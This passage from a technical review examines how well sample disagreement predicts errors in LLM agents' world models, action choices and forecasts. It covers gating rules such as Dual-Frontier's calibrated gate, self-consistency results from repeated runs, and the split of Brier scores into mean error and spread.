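The whole-page score would be the same for almost any click on this site. It equals the entropy of the change plus the average entropy remaining in the details once the change is known, and the second part can easily be larger. Twenty incidental details that each independently have a 5% chance of taking an unusual value contribute 5.7 bits, while uncertainty about whether the click succeeds adds at most one bit. More samples would give a better estimate of the total, but most of it would still come from the details.

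Embedding similarity can rate two pages as alike because they share most of their text, even when the important part differs. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-4-26B's predictions in ALFWorld matched the real observation exactly only 3.6% of the time, but had an average similarity to it of 0.68. Giving the model a memory of past actions and their results raised exact matches to 52.9%, but average similarity rose only to 0.80. A score that separates poor predictions from good ones so weakly would probably also be weak at separating samples that disagree from samples that agree.

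World models can avoid much of this problem by predicting only what changes. The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues recommends this for web pages, where a typical action changes only a few elements, but recommends predicting the full state in compact environments such as text games. It cites evidence that plain-English descriptions of changes work about as well as whole pages for choosing between actions a step or two ahead, but get worse faster as plans get longer. The DynaWeb system predicts the change and applies it to the old page, so it has a complete page from which to predict the next step.

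When a model is asked to predict changes, leaving something out implies that it will stay the same. If one sample lists only the item's disappearance and another also lists the end of the discount, the first implies that the discount stays. In a free description of the page, the same omission may mean only that the discount wasn't mentioned. The prompt should therefore tell the model to list every change it expects, or the software will count differences in thoroughness as disagreement.

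Software can also break a prediction into separate facts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues convert "The fridge 1 is open. In the fridge 1, you see an apple 1" into the facts ("fridge 1", "is", "open") and ("apple 1", "in", "fridge 1"). They use these facts to compare a prediction with the real observation, but the same method would work for comparing samples. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) stores an agent's beliefs about its environment in named fields, such as whether a tool is available or a subgoal is complete. One of its strategies checks the fields about which the model reports the most uncertainty. Disagreement between samples on each field could also be used to choose which fields to check.

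The entropies of separate fields don't add up to the entropy of the whole change. In the cart example, the two fields have entropies of 1.16 and 0.47 bits, but their joint entropy is only 1.16 bits, because you can tell from the new total whether the item has gone. Which fields to compare depends on the agent's next decision.

Asking a model for named fields can improve its predictions. When Ko and colleagues added an exception type and a validation score to their model's output, its match rate for terminal output rose from 59.4% to 62.8%. The model's confidence in the exception type also tracked the accuracy of the terminal output and the validation score, so low confidence in one well-chosen field may be a useful sign that the others are unreliable.

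Training can remove irrelevant detail too. The model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) learned to describe what the next state means and leave out details such as a game's item numbers. When it predicts a customer's reply, it considers several possibilities in its reasoning, then answers with one likely reply. If it gives the same reply every time, comparing only the final answers will show no disagreement, even though the reasoning lists alternatives.

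### How accurate these predictions are

Accuracy varies widely with the environment and with whether the model has been given examples or fine-tuned. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state in ScienceWorld with 57% accuracy, and with 73% after seeing three examples. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, models' accuracy reached only the mid-50s even with examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning helped much more, raising accuracy for a single step to about 99% in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. At that rate, a run of 50 steps has only a 61% chance of being error-free, if errors are independent.

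Average accuracy can hide failures on the transitions that matter most. In *WorldLLM* (2025), Levy, Colas and colleagues tested a small language model in a game where the player waters seeds and feeds animals to make them grow. Of the 168 test transitions, 120 involved only walking up to an object, and 21 involved making something grow. With rules inferred from random play, the model predicted the walking steps better, and the growing steps worse, than with rules inferred from more deliberate play. A model could score over 70% on this test by predicting only the walking steps correctly.

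*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared single steps with whole procedures on websites and desktop software. For single steps, a model chose between the real next observation and the other observation from the same run with the most similar wording. For whole procedures, the model wrote a plan, and a language model judged whether the plan matched a reference procedure.

| Model | Next state, choice of two | Whole procedure | Whole procedure, with tutorials |
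|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 77% | 50% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 65% | 95% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that these models understand immediate changes but lose accuracy over long procedures. This is plausible, but the two tests are hard to compare. Guessing scores 50% on the choice between two observations, and recognizing the right page is much easier than writing it. The procedures also consist of actions, so they test whether the model knows what to do more than whether it knows what will happen. Compounding errors could produce a similar drop even if long horizons pose no special difficulty, since a model that is right 86% of the time on each of three independent steps gets all three right only 64% of the time.

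The tutorials' large effect suggests that the models lacked facts about particular programs. But the reference procedures also came from tutorials, so this test was close to an open-book exam. Mei and colleagues don't report whether a model without a tutorial invents a different menu item in each sample or the same one every time. Only the first kind of error would show up as disagreement.

### When better predictions don't help the agent

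A more accurate world model doesn't always make an agent more successful. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained some agents to predict the real next observation and others to predict a mismatched one. Training on mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy by 15 to 62%, but the two groups' success rates on a single attempt differed by less than 3%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found something similar in ScienceWorld. Clearing their world model's memory before each test run cut exact matches from 52% to 21%, but clearing it before each planning task cut the agent's success by only about one percentage point. They explain that a wrong forecast hurts the agent only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct after seeing the real result. The planning agent could also keep its memory across five attempts at the same task, which made the loss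 smaller.

Agents can also misuse accurate predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a simulator for navigation, puzzle and robot-arm tasks. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Access to it lowered the average success of six models by 4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gained one or two points, and one model's average didn't change.

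The agents often got stuck in loops of planning and replanning, and runs with more simulator calls tended to fail more often. Forcing agents to simulate before every action lowered average performance further. Qian and colleagues also found that agents tended to ask the simulator to confirm a single guess. They suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing the results instead.

### Dual-Frontier's comparison of gates

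*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules, called gates, for deciding when to follow a world model. In the main test, a small agent, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, first proposes a tool call. The world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, then proposes a revised call and predicts its consequences. Each gate selects either the original call or the revision, which is the same for every gate. The tool calls come from BFCL v4, API-Bank and NexusRaven, and a call succeeds only if all of it matches the reference.

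Two of the rules need no score, since one always keeps the agent's call and the other always accepts the revision. Three gates each apply a fixed threshold to a single signal. The confidence gate requires an average confidence of at least 0.70. The consistency gate applies a threshold of 3/7 to κ, an agreement score taken from repeated world-model outputs. The pessimistic gate caps the highest predicted risk at 0.22. The appendix describing the gates gives no formula for κ, so it is unclear whether κ compares the revised calls or their predicted consequences. The threshold suggests that three matching outputs out of seven are enough, so a revision could pass even when most outputs disagree with it.

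The calibrated gate, which gives the paper its name, accepts a revision only if

S − B − ξ > 0

S is the revision's average predicted advantage over the original call, from L evaluations scored between −1 and 1. The term ξ = √(2 ln(1/δ) / L) allows for the small number of evaluations, where δ is the accepted chance that this allowance is too small. With ten evaluations and δ = 0.05, ξ is 0.77, so S would have to be very large.

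B bounds the world model's error, and calculating it requires real results. Zhu and colleagues set aside 20% of the requests and measure how far the predicted advantage was from the true one, beyond what ξ allows. They combine low confidence, low agreement and high risk into a score ψ, which they subtract from each measured error. With 99 such requests and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, they take the 90th smallest difference and add it to the ψ of each new request. If new requests resemble the old ones, the sum is at least as large as the error in at least 90% of cases. The calibrated gate therefore uses agreement too, but known errors determine how large a margin is required.

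The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the share of revisions that each rule accepted.

| Rule | BFCL success | BFCL accepted | API-Bank success | API-Bank accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 69.1% | 0% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Always follow the world model | 22.5% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Confidence gate | 35.1% | 99.5% | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Consistency gate | 46.4% | 80.9% | 97.2% | 84.7% |
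| Pessimistic gate | 41.6% | 82.3% | 94.3% | 85.4% |
| Calibrated gate | 78.1% | 55.6% | 98.6% | 61.8% |

The first two rows account for most of the difference between the benchmarks. On BFCL, the agent was correct 69.1% of the time and the revisions 22.5%, so a wrong revision would have replaced a correct call on at least 46.6% of requests. The consistency gate rejected only 19.1% of revisions. Even if every rejected revision had been a harmful one, the agent would still have lost a correct call on more than a quarter of requests. On API-Bank, the revisions were correct about as often as the agent, so accepting most of them did little harm on average, and a gate could improve accuracy by choosing well between the agent's call and the revision. The consistency gate accepted similar shares of revisions on both benchmarks, which suggests that the world model repeated its bad revisions about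 as consistently as its good ones.

However, the reported success rates for the gates can't all be correct. A gate succeeds only when it accepts a right revision or rejects a revision when the agent's call was right, so its success rate can't exceed the share of revisions that are right plus the share it rejects. For the consistency gate on API-Bank, that limit is 82% (66.7% + 15.3%), but the paper reports 97.2%. For the calibrated gate on BFCL, the limit is about 67%, but the paper reports 78.1%. The confidence gate rejected only 0.4% of the API-Bank revisions, yet its reported success rate is 22 points higher than that of always accepting them. Either the success rates or the acceptance rates must be wrong, so I would not rely on the size of any gate's advantage.

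Even if the figures were right, the comparison would be biased toward calibration, because the calibrated gate was calibrated on known results from each benchmark while the other gates used one threshold for all of them. A fairer test would use the same 20% of requests to choose the consistency gate's threshold.

### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

The theoretical part of *Dual-Frontier* doesn't depend on these figures. It includes a proof that prediction accuracy alone can't show whether a decision is safe. Suppose action A succeeds with a probability of 0.50 and action B with 0.49, but the world model gives B a probability of 0.51. The model is exactly right about A and off by only 0.02 on B, yet it recommends B, the worse action. Any error, however small, can have this effect if the two actions' success probabilities are close enough.

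The expected loss in this example is only 1% of the value of success, so a reversed choice doesn't necessarily do much harm. The total loss becomes large if success is worth a great deal or the agent makes the same choice many times.

Suppose the next state records whether an order went through and which advertisement the page shows. A world model gives the right probability for the order but always predicts the wrong advertisement. Every predicted page is wrong, and the distance between the predicted and true distributions is as large as it can be, but the model still ranks every action correctly if only the order matters. Entropy over whole pages would rise if the model varied its wrong advertisements and fall if it repeated one, but neither change would affect the decision.

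Zhu and colleagues compare the predicted advantage of a change with a bound on the error that could affect that choice. In small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, accepting every change with a positive predicted advantage did harm in 5.10% of cases. Requiring the advantage to exceed the error bound reduced this to 0.30%. The number of observations needed to confirm an advantage grows with the inverse square of its true size, so an advantage half as large takes about four times as many.

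They also prove that ordinary logs may not be enough to determine whether the agent or its world model caused a failure, because the answer can depend on actions the agent never tried. In 400 pairs of worlds that differed only in the result of one untried action, attribution from the existing logs was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Testing the untried action raised accuracy to 100%.

### Direct tests of disagreement

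No published test appears to compare disagreement among sampled next states with prediction error for text games, web pages or tool calls, though the field is new and growing quickly, so a little-noticed one may exist. *Dual-Frontier* comes close because it has a consistency gate, but it checks whether the chosen tool call was right, not whether the predicted consequence came true. Ko and colleagues check predictions against real results, but they use token probabilities rather than disagreement among samples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also filter predictions by token probability, and mention agreement among samples only as an alternative for models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

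ALFWorld would be a good place to start. For each action, software could sample ten predictions, split them into separate facts, and measure disagreement only about the facts that the action might change. It could then perform the action and check which predicted facts were right. Actions with one possible result would test whether disagreement reveals errors. Opening an unsearched container would test whether disagreement matches the true uncertainty, which can be calculated from the game's rules for placing objects. If the apple were equally likely to be in any of eight containers, a model whose samples always predicted an empty container would be right seven times out of eight, but its entropy of zero would be 0.54 bits too low.

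## Disagreement over the next action and over its outcome

Before each step, an agent's software can prompt the model several times for the next action, or it can fix one action and prompt several times for a prediction of its outcome. Several published gates sample only actions, because an agent has to propose actions anyway and can do so without a world model.

*PlanU* (2025) treats uncertainty about the next action and uncertainty about its outcome as different sources of error. Random variation in a language model's answers can produce a wrong action when the model acts as the agent, and a wrong prediction of the next state when it acts as the world model.

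### Four combinations

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive the folder "reports". The software samples ten next actions and then, for each distinct action, samples ten predictions of where the files will end up.

In the simplest case, the samples agree on both the next action and its outcome. For example, the prompt includes a listing that shows "archive" as an empty folder, all ten sampled actions are "mv reports archive", and all ten predictions are that the "reports" folder will end up inside "archive". The agent can then run the command, though the samples may still share a mistake.

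Given the same listing, five samples might propose mv and five might propose copying the folder into "archive" and deleting the original. Both actions leave the same files in the same place, so the disagreement is harmless unless the user cares about file dates, which a plain copy resets. A gate that required agreement on the action would stop the agent unnecessarily.

Without the listing, all ten samples still propose mv, but six predict a move into a directory, three a renaming and one a failure. A gate based only on actions would let the command through, because the samples agree on the action.

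Samples can also disagree over both the action and its outcome. Half might propose mv, with their outcome predictions again split 6-3-1, and half might propose adding the folder to "archive.zip". The ten predictions for the second action might be split evenly between the command replacing an existing file of that name and adding to it.

Disagreement over actions is still useful, because it can reveal an unclear request. Predictions of what `mv` will do take the action as given, so they can't show that the user wanted a compressed file. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li and colleagues used the entropy of proposed actions to decide when their agent should ask the customer a question.

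When an agent's sampled actions disagree, it is hard to tell whether the request is unclear, the model lacks knowledge, or the step has several good options. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open problem. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) illustrates it with a small test in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. The test scored how ambiguous the agent's choice of action was at each of 178 decisions. The agent's preferred action differed from that of a built-in planner 17.8% of the time in the least ambiguous quarter of decisions and 45.5% of the time in the most ambiguous quarter. The paper notes that these are not error rates. A grid often has several equally short routes to a goal, so some of the differences were probably harmless.

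### Separating the action from its effect

Let A be an action drawn from the agent's samples and O an outcome that the world model predicts for it. The entropy of the outcome splits into two parts:

H(O) = H(O|A) + I(A;O)

H(O) is the entropy of all the predicted outcomes together, with each action weighted by how often the agent proposes it. H(O|A) is the average entropy that remains once the action is fixed. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the predicted outcome depends on the action. It is zero when every proposed action leads to the same distribution of predicted outcomes.

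The table gives these quantities in bits for the archiving example, along with the entropy of the actions, H(A). "Within actions" is H(O|A), and "between actions" is I(A;O).

| Proposed actions and predicted outcomes | Actions | Within actions | Between actions | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All move; all predict "inside" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half move, half copy and delete; same result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
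| Half move, half compress; each result certain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All move; predictions split 6-3-1 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Half move (6-3-1), half compress (5-5) | 1 | 1.15 | 1 | 2.15 |

The action entropy, H(A), is the same for the choice between the two safe routes as for the choice between moving and compressing. Only the mutual information between action and outcome shows that the second choice matters. Mutual information can't exceed H(A), so it is zero when every sample proposes the same action. H(O|A), the entropy of the outcome given the action, has no such limit, so samples can agree on an action and still disagree about its outcome.

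Oh and colleagues instead define the uncertainty of one turn as H(A) + H(O|A), the joint entropy of the action and what follows it. This sum is one bit both for the two safe routes and for the choice between moving and compressing, because it counts disagreement over actions in full even when the actions lead to the same result.

They also warn that the second term is hard to estimate. In a simulated customer-service test, they used the agent's own token probabilities to estimate how uncertain the user's messages were, and the estimates differed markedly from those of the model playing the user. They suggest using another language model as an approximate world model.

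A gate that decides whether to run a chosen action should use the entropy for that action, H(O|A = a), because the average over actions can be very different. Suppose nine of ten samples propose listing "archive", which changes no files and so has zero entropy, and one proposes mv, which has an entropy of 1.30 bits. The average is 0.1 × 1.30, or 0.13 bits, but an agent that acts on a single random sample will run mv one time in ten, and the relevant entropy is then 1.30 bits. If nine samples proposed mv and one proposed listing, the average would be 1.17 bits even when the agent chose the harmless listing.

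Here, "outcome" must mean the effect on the files, not the text a command prints. The output of a directory listing can be very uncertain, because the agent runs the listing to find out what is there. A gate that treated this uncertainty as a warning would block the check that could resolve it.

### Running the same agent ten times

Most evidence on whether an agent's disagreement with itself predicts failure comes from repeated runs of whole tasks. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two passages. Each model could search a set of ten paragraphs, retrieve one, or submit an answer. Each answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs.

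The average number of distinct action sequences per question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy was between 82% and 87% when a model's ten runs followed at most two sequences, and between 41% and 65% when they followed four or more.

Scores based on this consistency predicted a wrong majority answer with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. Mehta reports the best score for each model, apparently chosen on the same questions, so the figures are probably a little high. The best score was the entropy of the final answers for three models and the number of action sequences for Gemini 3 Pro.

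Mehta also tested selective prediction with three runs. The table shows accuracy for a single run, a majority vote of three, and answering only when all three agree.

| Model | Best AUROC | One run | Majority of three | All three agree | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
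| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Requiring agreement raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three models but left roughly 40 to 45% of questions unanswered. Gemini gained only about one point, even though it had the highest AUROC.

Mehta attributes this to Gemini making many consistent errors relative to the questions it got right despite behaving inconsistently. The published counts don't fit that explanation well. Gemini was consistently wrong on 9% of questions, the same as GPT-5, and inconsistent but right on 14%, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5. It seems more likely that Gemini's runs often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. Differences between the routes would then indicate errors that the matching answers don't, which would also explain why the number of sequences was Gemini's best score.

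Agreement among three runs is weak evidence about any one question. An answer that a model gives half the time will appear in all three runs one time in eight. Mehta's general bound on the error in the measured agreement share is √(ln(2/δ) / 2k) for k runs, where δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the bound. At δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.78 for three runs and 0.43 for ten.

Agreement can also come from the service that runs the model. Gemini initially produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs at the same temperature, and the sequences varied properly only after Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

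### Difficulty and consistent mistakes

Hard questions could cause both inconsistent behavior and wrong answers, so Mehta grouped the questions by average accuracy across all four models. Among the 132 easy questions, consistent behavior was associated with higher accuracy for Gemini (16.5 points), Llama (11.2) and GPT-5 (6.8), but not for Claude (−0.5). Among the 32 questions of medium difficulty, it was associated with higher accuracy for all four models, though some groups contained as few as six questions.

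On the 36 hard questions, the gap reversed for three models, partly because of marking errors. About 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were correct but written differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". With a more lenient marking rule, all four gaps were positive.

The correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy, adjusted for difficulty as a continuous measure, was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Difficulty seems to explain much of the original association for every model except Gemini. However, the adjustment may overcorrect, because the difficulty measure includes each model's own accuracy.

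Between 5.5% and 10% of questions were consistently wrong, meaning that the runs followed at most two action sequences and the majority answer was wrong. These questions limit how many errors any filter based on consistency can catch. They made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which consistent errors persist in better models.

Voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong searches, which can commit an agent to a wrong line of inquiry, so that several runs make the same mistake and outvote the correct ones. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, whereas an agent can refuse to answer whenever its runs disagree. Mehta contrasts the small gain with the 5 to 17 points that Wang and colleagues gained by voting on chains of reasoning, but the comparison is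 loose because Wang and colleagues used older models and 40 samples. Even with ten runs, though, voting changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.4 points.

Agreement between runs on their second action predicted a correct final answer with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. This weaker result is the most relevant one for a gate that has to act early, though it doesn't quite test resampling one decision, because runs that differ in their first action are in different situations by the second. Llama's runs matched on the first action only 38% of the time.

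Mehta repeated part of the study on 50 software tasks, and the models ranked in the same order for consistency. That part had no per-task success labels, so it doesn't show whether inconsistency predicts failure when actions change files.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, score an agent by how much two runs from the same state are expected to disagree in their later actions. They warn against treating consistency as a goal in itself, since a stable agent can fail consistently. When they trained agents to lower this score, final task progress improved in all eight test settings. But such training could also make an agent's remaining errors more consistent, and disagreement would then be a less reliable warning of them.

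*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) compared behavior across different tasks. GPT-4o and an agent based on Llama 405B each solved about a quarter of their software tasks, but GPT-4o scored 0.81 for consistency and the Llama agent scored 0.07. The size of this gap depends on the measure, since all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54 when Banerjee and Raichura directly compared standardized features of the runs.

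### Warnings in the middle of a run

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues tested five models, ranging from 27 billion to one trillion parameters, on three sets of hard research questions. Each model ran as an agent that could search the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At each step, the software recorded the agent's stated confidence and four scores based on token probabilities.

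Every score had a mean AUROC of at most 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were complete. Combining the scores in a trained classifier didn't help. Stated confidence predicted the outcome well only at the last step, where it was 15 points higher than its average over the first 70% of the run in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones.

Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which a model moves from one line of search to another. On BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions, 87% of runs included at least one switch, and the average run had 8.5. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last switch, but had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. For one model, the same pattern appeared when easy, medium and hard questions were analyzed separately, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

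The question also didn't match the label. In the main prompt, the researchers asked the model how likely the next search was to return useful information, but they compared its reply with whether the final answer was right. A run can easily fail despite a good search. However, they found the same pattern in a smaller test when they asked about the final answer, so the wording can't fully explain it.

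A gate must allow or block an action before it happens, so it can't use the confidence that an agent states at the end. For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this gave better accuracy than making the agent reconsider midway. Restarting works for these tasks because searching and reading change nothing, but it can't restore a folder that an agent has overwritten.

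The weak midway results don't show that a gate on outcomes would fail, because such a gate only has to predict the effect of the next action. For example, whether mv will rename a folder depends on the current state of the file system, and a later change of plan won't affect it. But the study doesn't show that the gate would work either, because it has no labels for the effects of single actions and tested scores based on repeated sampling only on finished runs.

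Results were more encouraging on TerminalBench, a set of 89 tasks in which agents run shell commands. Halfway through a run, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the model. Agents switched paths about twice per run. Li and colleagues suggest that lasting changes make it harder to abandon a plan, so early confidence is a better guide to the result.

### Gates that compare only actions

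*Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) describes a low-compute check on proposed actions. The software samples two actions and runs the action if they match. Otherwise it keeps sampling until at least 75% of the samples agree or it reaches a limit of four or eight samples. If the first two differ, it therefore can't reach 75% agreement before the fourth sample.

In a simulated house, the version with a limit of four used 15.1 model calls per task, compared with 24.7 for always sampling four actions. Both succeeded on 36.7% of tasks, as did an agent that sampled only one action per step and used 5.9 calls. So the gate only reduced extra sampling that hadn't raised the success rate. The test used a small model, with 3 billion parameters, and only 30 tasks.

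*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found votes over actions more useful. Its software samples candidate actions at each step and calls a model to arbitrate only when the vote is uncertain. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites, this raised success from 42.4% with a plain majority vote to 47.9%, while using 12% fewer tokens. On a second set of web tasks, it succeeded 32.0% of the time, compared with 27.4% when the model arbitrated at every step. Disagreement over actions can therefore show where extra reasoning would help. Neither system samples predictions of what the chosen action will do, so neither would detect uncertainty about the outcome when the proposed actions all agree.

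### A gate that uses both signals

A gate that also samples outcomes could work like this:

1. Sample one action. If it only reads information, run it.
2. Otherwise, sample four more actions from the same state, and group those that do the same thing.
3. Sample ten outcomes for the action that the agent intends to take, and group them by the decision they call for.
4. If the outcomes split, look up the missing fact or try the action on a copy. If they agree on a bad result, choose another action.
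5. If the outcomes agree on an acceptable result but the proposed actions differed, sample ten outcomes for each alternative. Go ahead if the results are equivalent, and ask the user if they aren't.

The third step, sampling outcomes, is necessary even when all five actions agree. Sampling outcomes only after the actions disagree would take less compute, but it would skip the mv command, whose predicted outcomes split 6-3-1 even though the actions agreed.

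A reading action takes one model call, and an action that changes something takes at least 15. Each alternative in the last step adds ten, up to 55 calls if all five proposals differ. A run of 30 steps with three changes and no alternatives to compare would take 27 + 45 = 72 calls, compared with 30 without a gate and 450 with full sampling at every step. Using a model to compare the samples would add more calls. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) describes a similarly structured system that samples N actions and M yes-or-no verdicts on each, for N + NM calls, and picks the action with the highest average verdict.

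Existing outcome gates often make fewer predictions. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li and colleagues describe gates that simulate one action and let the agent take it only if the prediction indicates success. If success means the folder ends up inside "archive", a gate that samples one prediction would approve the mv command six times out of ten.

Outcome samples also apply only to the action whose outcome they predict. In Zhang and colleagues' planner, the agent may change its draft action after reading a prediction. The software then queries the world model again to keep the model's memory accurate, but a gate would need a new set of samples for the new action.

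Both signals can miss a mistake that every sample shares. *World Action Verifier* (2026) warns that disagreement among world-model predictions becomes much less reliable in situations the model has rarely encountered, where a check is most needed. In tool-call tests by Zhu and colleagues, a gate based on agreement also let many bad revisions through. Always requiring a trial run or a person's approval for a fixed list of irreversible actions would give some protection when every sample agrees.

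No published study appears to have compared disagreement over the next action with disagreement over its outcome on the same decisions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) comes closest, comparing ways of choosing an action in games. Choosing the action with the best predicted consequence succeeded 66.4% of the time, 9.5 points more than a majority vote over actions. Using the real consequences raised this to 70.4%. Predicted outcomes therefore contain useful information that the vote misses. But the world model made only one prediction per action, so the experiment did not test whether disagreement among predictions would have identified the bad choices.

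In a direct test, researchers would record the entropy over the next action and over its predicted outcome before each action that changes something. They would then run the action on a copy of the environment and check whether the result matched the prediction and was acceptable. They could restore the copy each time to try every proposed action from the same state. This would let them measure how often disagreement over actions is harmless, and how often a unanimous choice has an effect that the agent failed to predict.

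## Spread among forecasts of real-world events

An agent can't always try an action on a copy first. Suppose it is about to order extra stock because a tariff may take effect next month. Its software can prompt a model ten times for the probability that the tariff takes effect, and each sample is a number instead of a description. Researchers have studied such forecasts mainly on questions about politics, economics and sport. Forecasters don't control these events, so the findings may not carry over fully to the effects of an agent's own actions.

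When samples are probabilities, the spread of the forecasts and the closeness of their mean to 50% are different signals. If ten forecasts are all 50%, the agreement share is 1 and the entropy across samples is zero, yet the model is as uncertain about the event as it can be.

Let p_i be one of n forecasts and p̄ their mean. If software picked a forecast at random and then drew a yes (1) or no (0) with that probability, the variance of the result would be p̄(1 − p̄), which is highest at a mean of 50%. It splits into two parts:

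p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/n) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) + (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − p̄)²

The first part is the average uncertainty within each forecast, and the second is the variance (spread) of the forecasts. The formula for mutual information in an ensemble splits entropy in the same way.

| Ten forecasts | Mean | Total | Within forecasts | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Five at 10%, five at 90% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
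| All 5% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |

Ten forecasts of 50% have the same mean as an even split between 10% and 90%, and the same spread as ten forecasts of 5%, so software needs both the mean and the spread to distinguish the three cases. The two signals aren't independent, though, because the variance can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean forecast. The maximum variance is 0.0475 for a mean of 5% and 0.25 for a mean of 50%.

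### The Brier score and the gain from averaging

The usual measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Like cross-entropy, the expected Brier score splits into chance and model error. If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where the first term is chance and the second is model error.

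To compare single forecasts with their mean, write p_i − o as (p_i − p̄) + (p̄ − o) and square it. When we average over the samples, the cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. This leaves

(1/n) Σ_i (p_i − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − p̄)²

The average score of the samples equals the score of their mean plus their variance.

Suppose three samples give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and the event happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.407. The mean forecast of 0.4 scores 0.360, which is better by 0.047, the variance of the samples. If the event doesn't happen, the average score is 0.207 and the mean forecast scores 0.160, so the difference is again 0.047. Three forecasts of 0.4 would have no spread, but their mean would get the same score. Spread therefore measures how much the mean forecast improves on a typical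 single forecast, not how wrong the mean is.

A large gain from averaging doesn't make the average forecast accurate. If two models forecast 0.8 and the event happens, their mean has a Brier score of 0.04. Adding a third model that forecasts 0.1 raises the variance, and therefore the gain from averaging, from zero to 0.109, but the score of the mean worsens to 0.188. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates.

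The identity also means that single forecasts will score worse on questions with more spread, even if the mean is equally accurate on every question. A fair test of spread as a warning sign therefore has to score the mean.

### Spread as a warning of forecast error

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared spread with two other warning signs of forecast error. They collected 11,355 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market. The test set contained 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended.

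The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a language model with one billion parameters that reads a question and a larger model's forecast. It returns a distribution over the event's probability, built from Beta distributions, which are flexible curves on the range from 0 to 1. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance is the warning score. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but variances of about 0.005 and 0.04.

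The calibrator can't learn which of these two curves to use from outcomes alone, because both receive the same penalty whether the event happens or not. Dai, Teehan and colleagues therefore also trained it to match the distribution of human forecasts on each question.

They plotted the Brier score against each signal. The model's stated confidence was a noisy predictor of error. The variance of repeated samples was more informative, but it discriminated less well among the most uncertain questions. The calibrator's variance tracked error most consistently. The results are curves smoothed over 300 questions at a time, with no correlation or AUROC, so they rank the three signals but don't show how much the signals differ.

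These are the Brier scores of the forecasts themselves. Claude's average uses three samples and the others use ten.

| Model | One forecast | Average of samples | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.133 |
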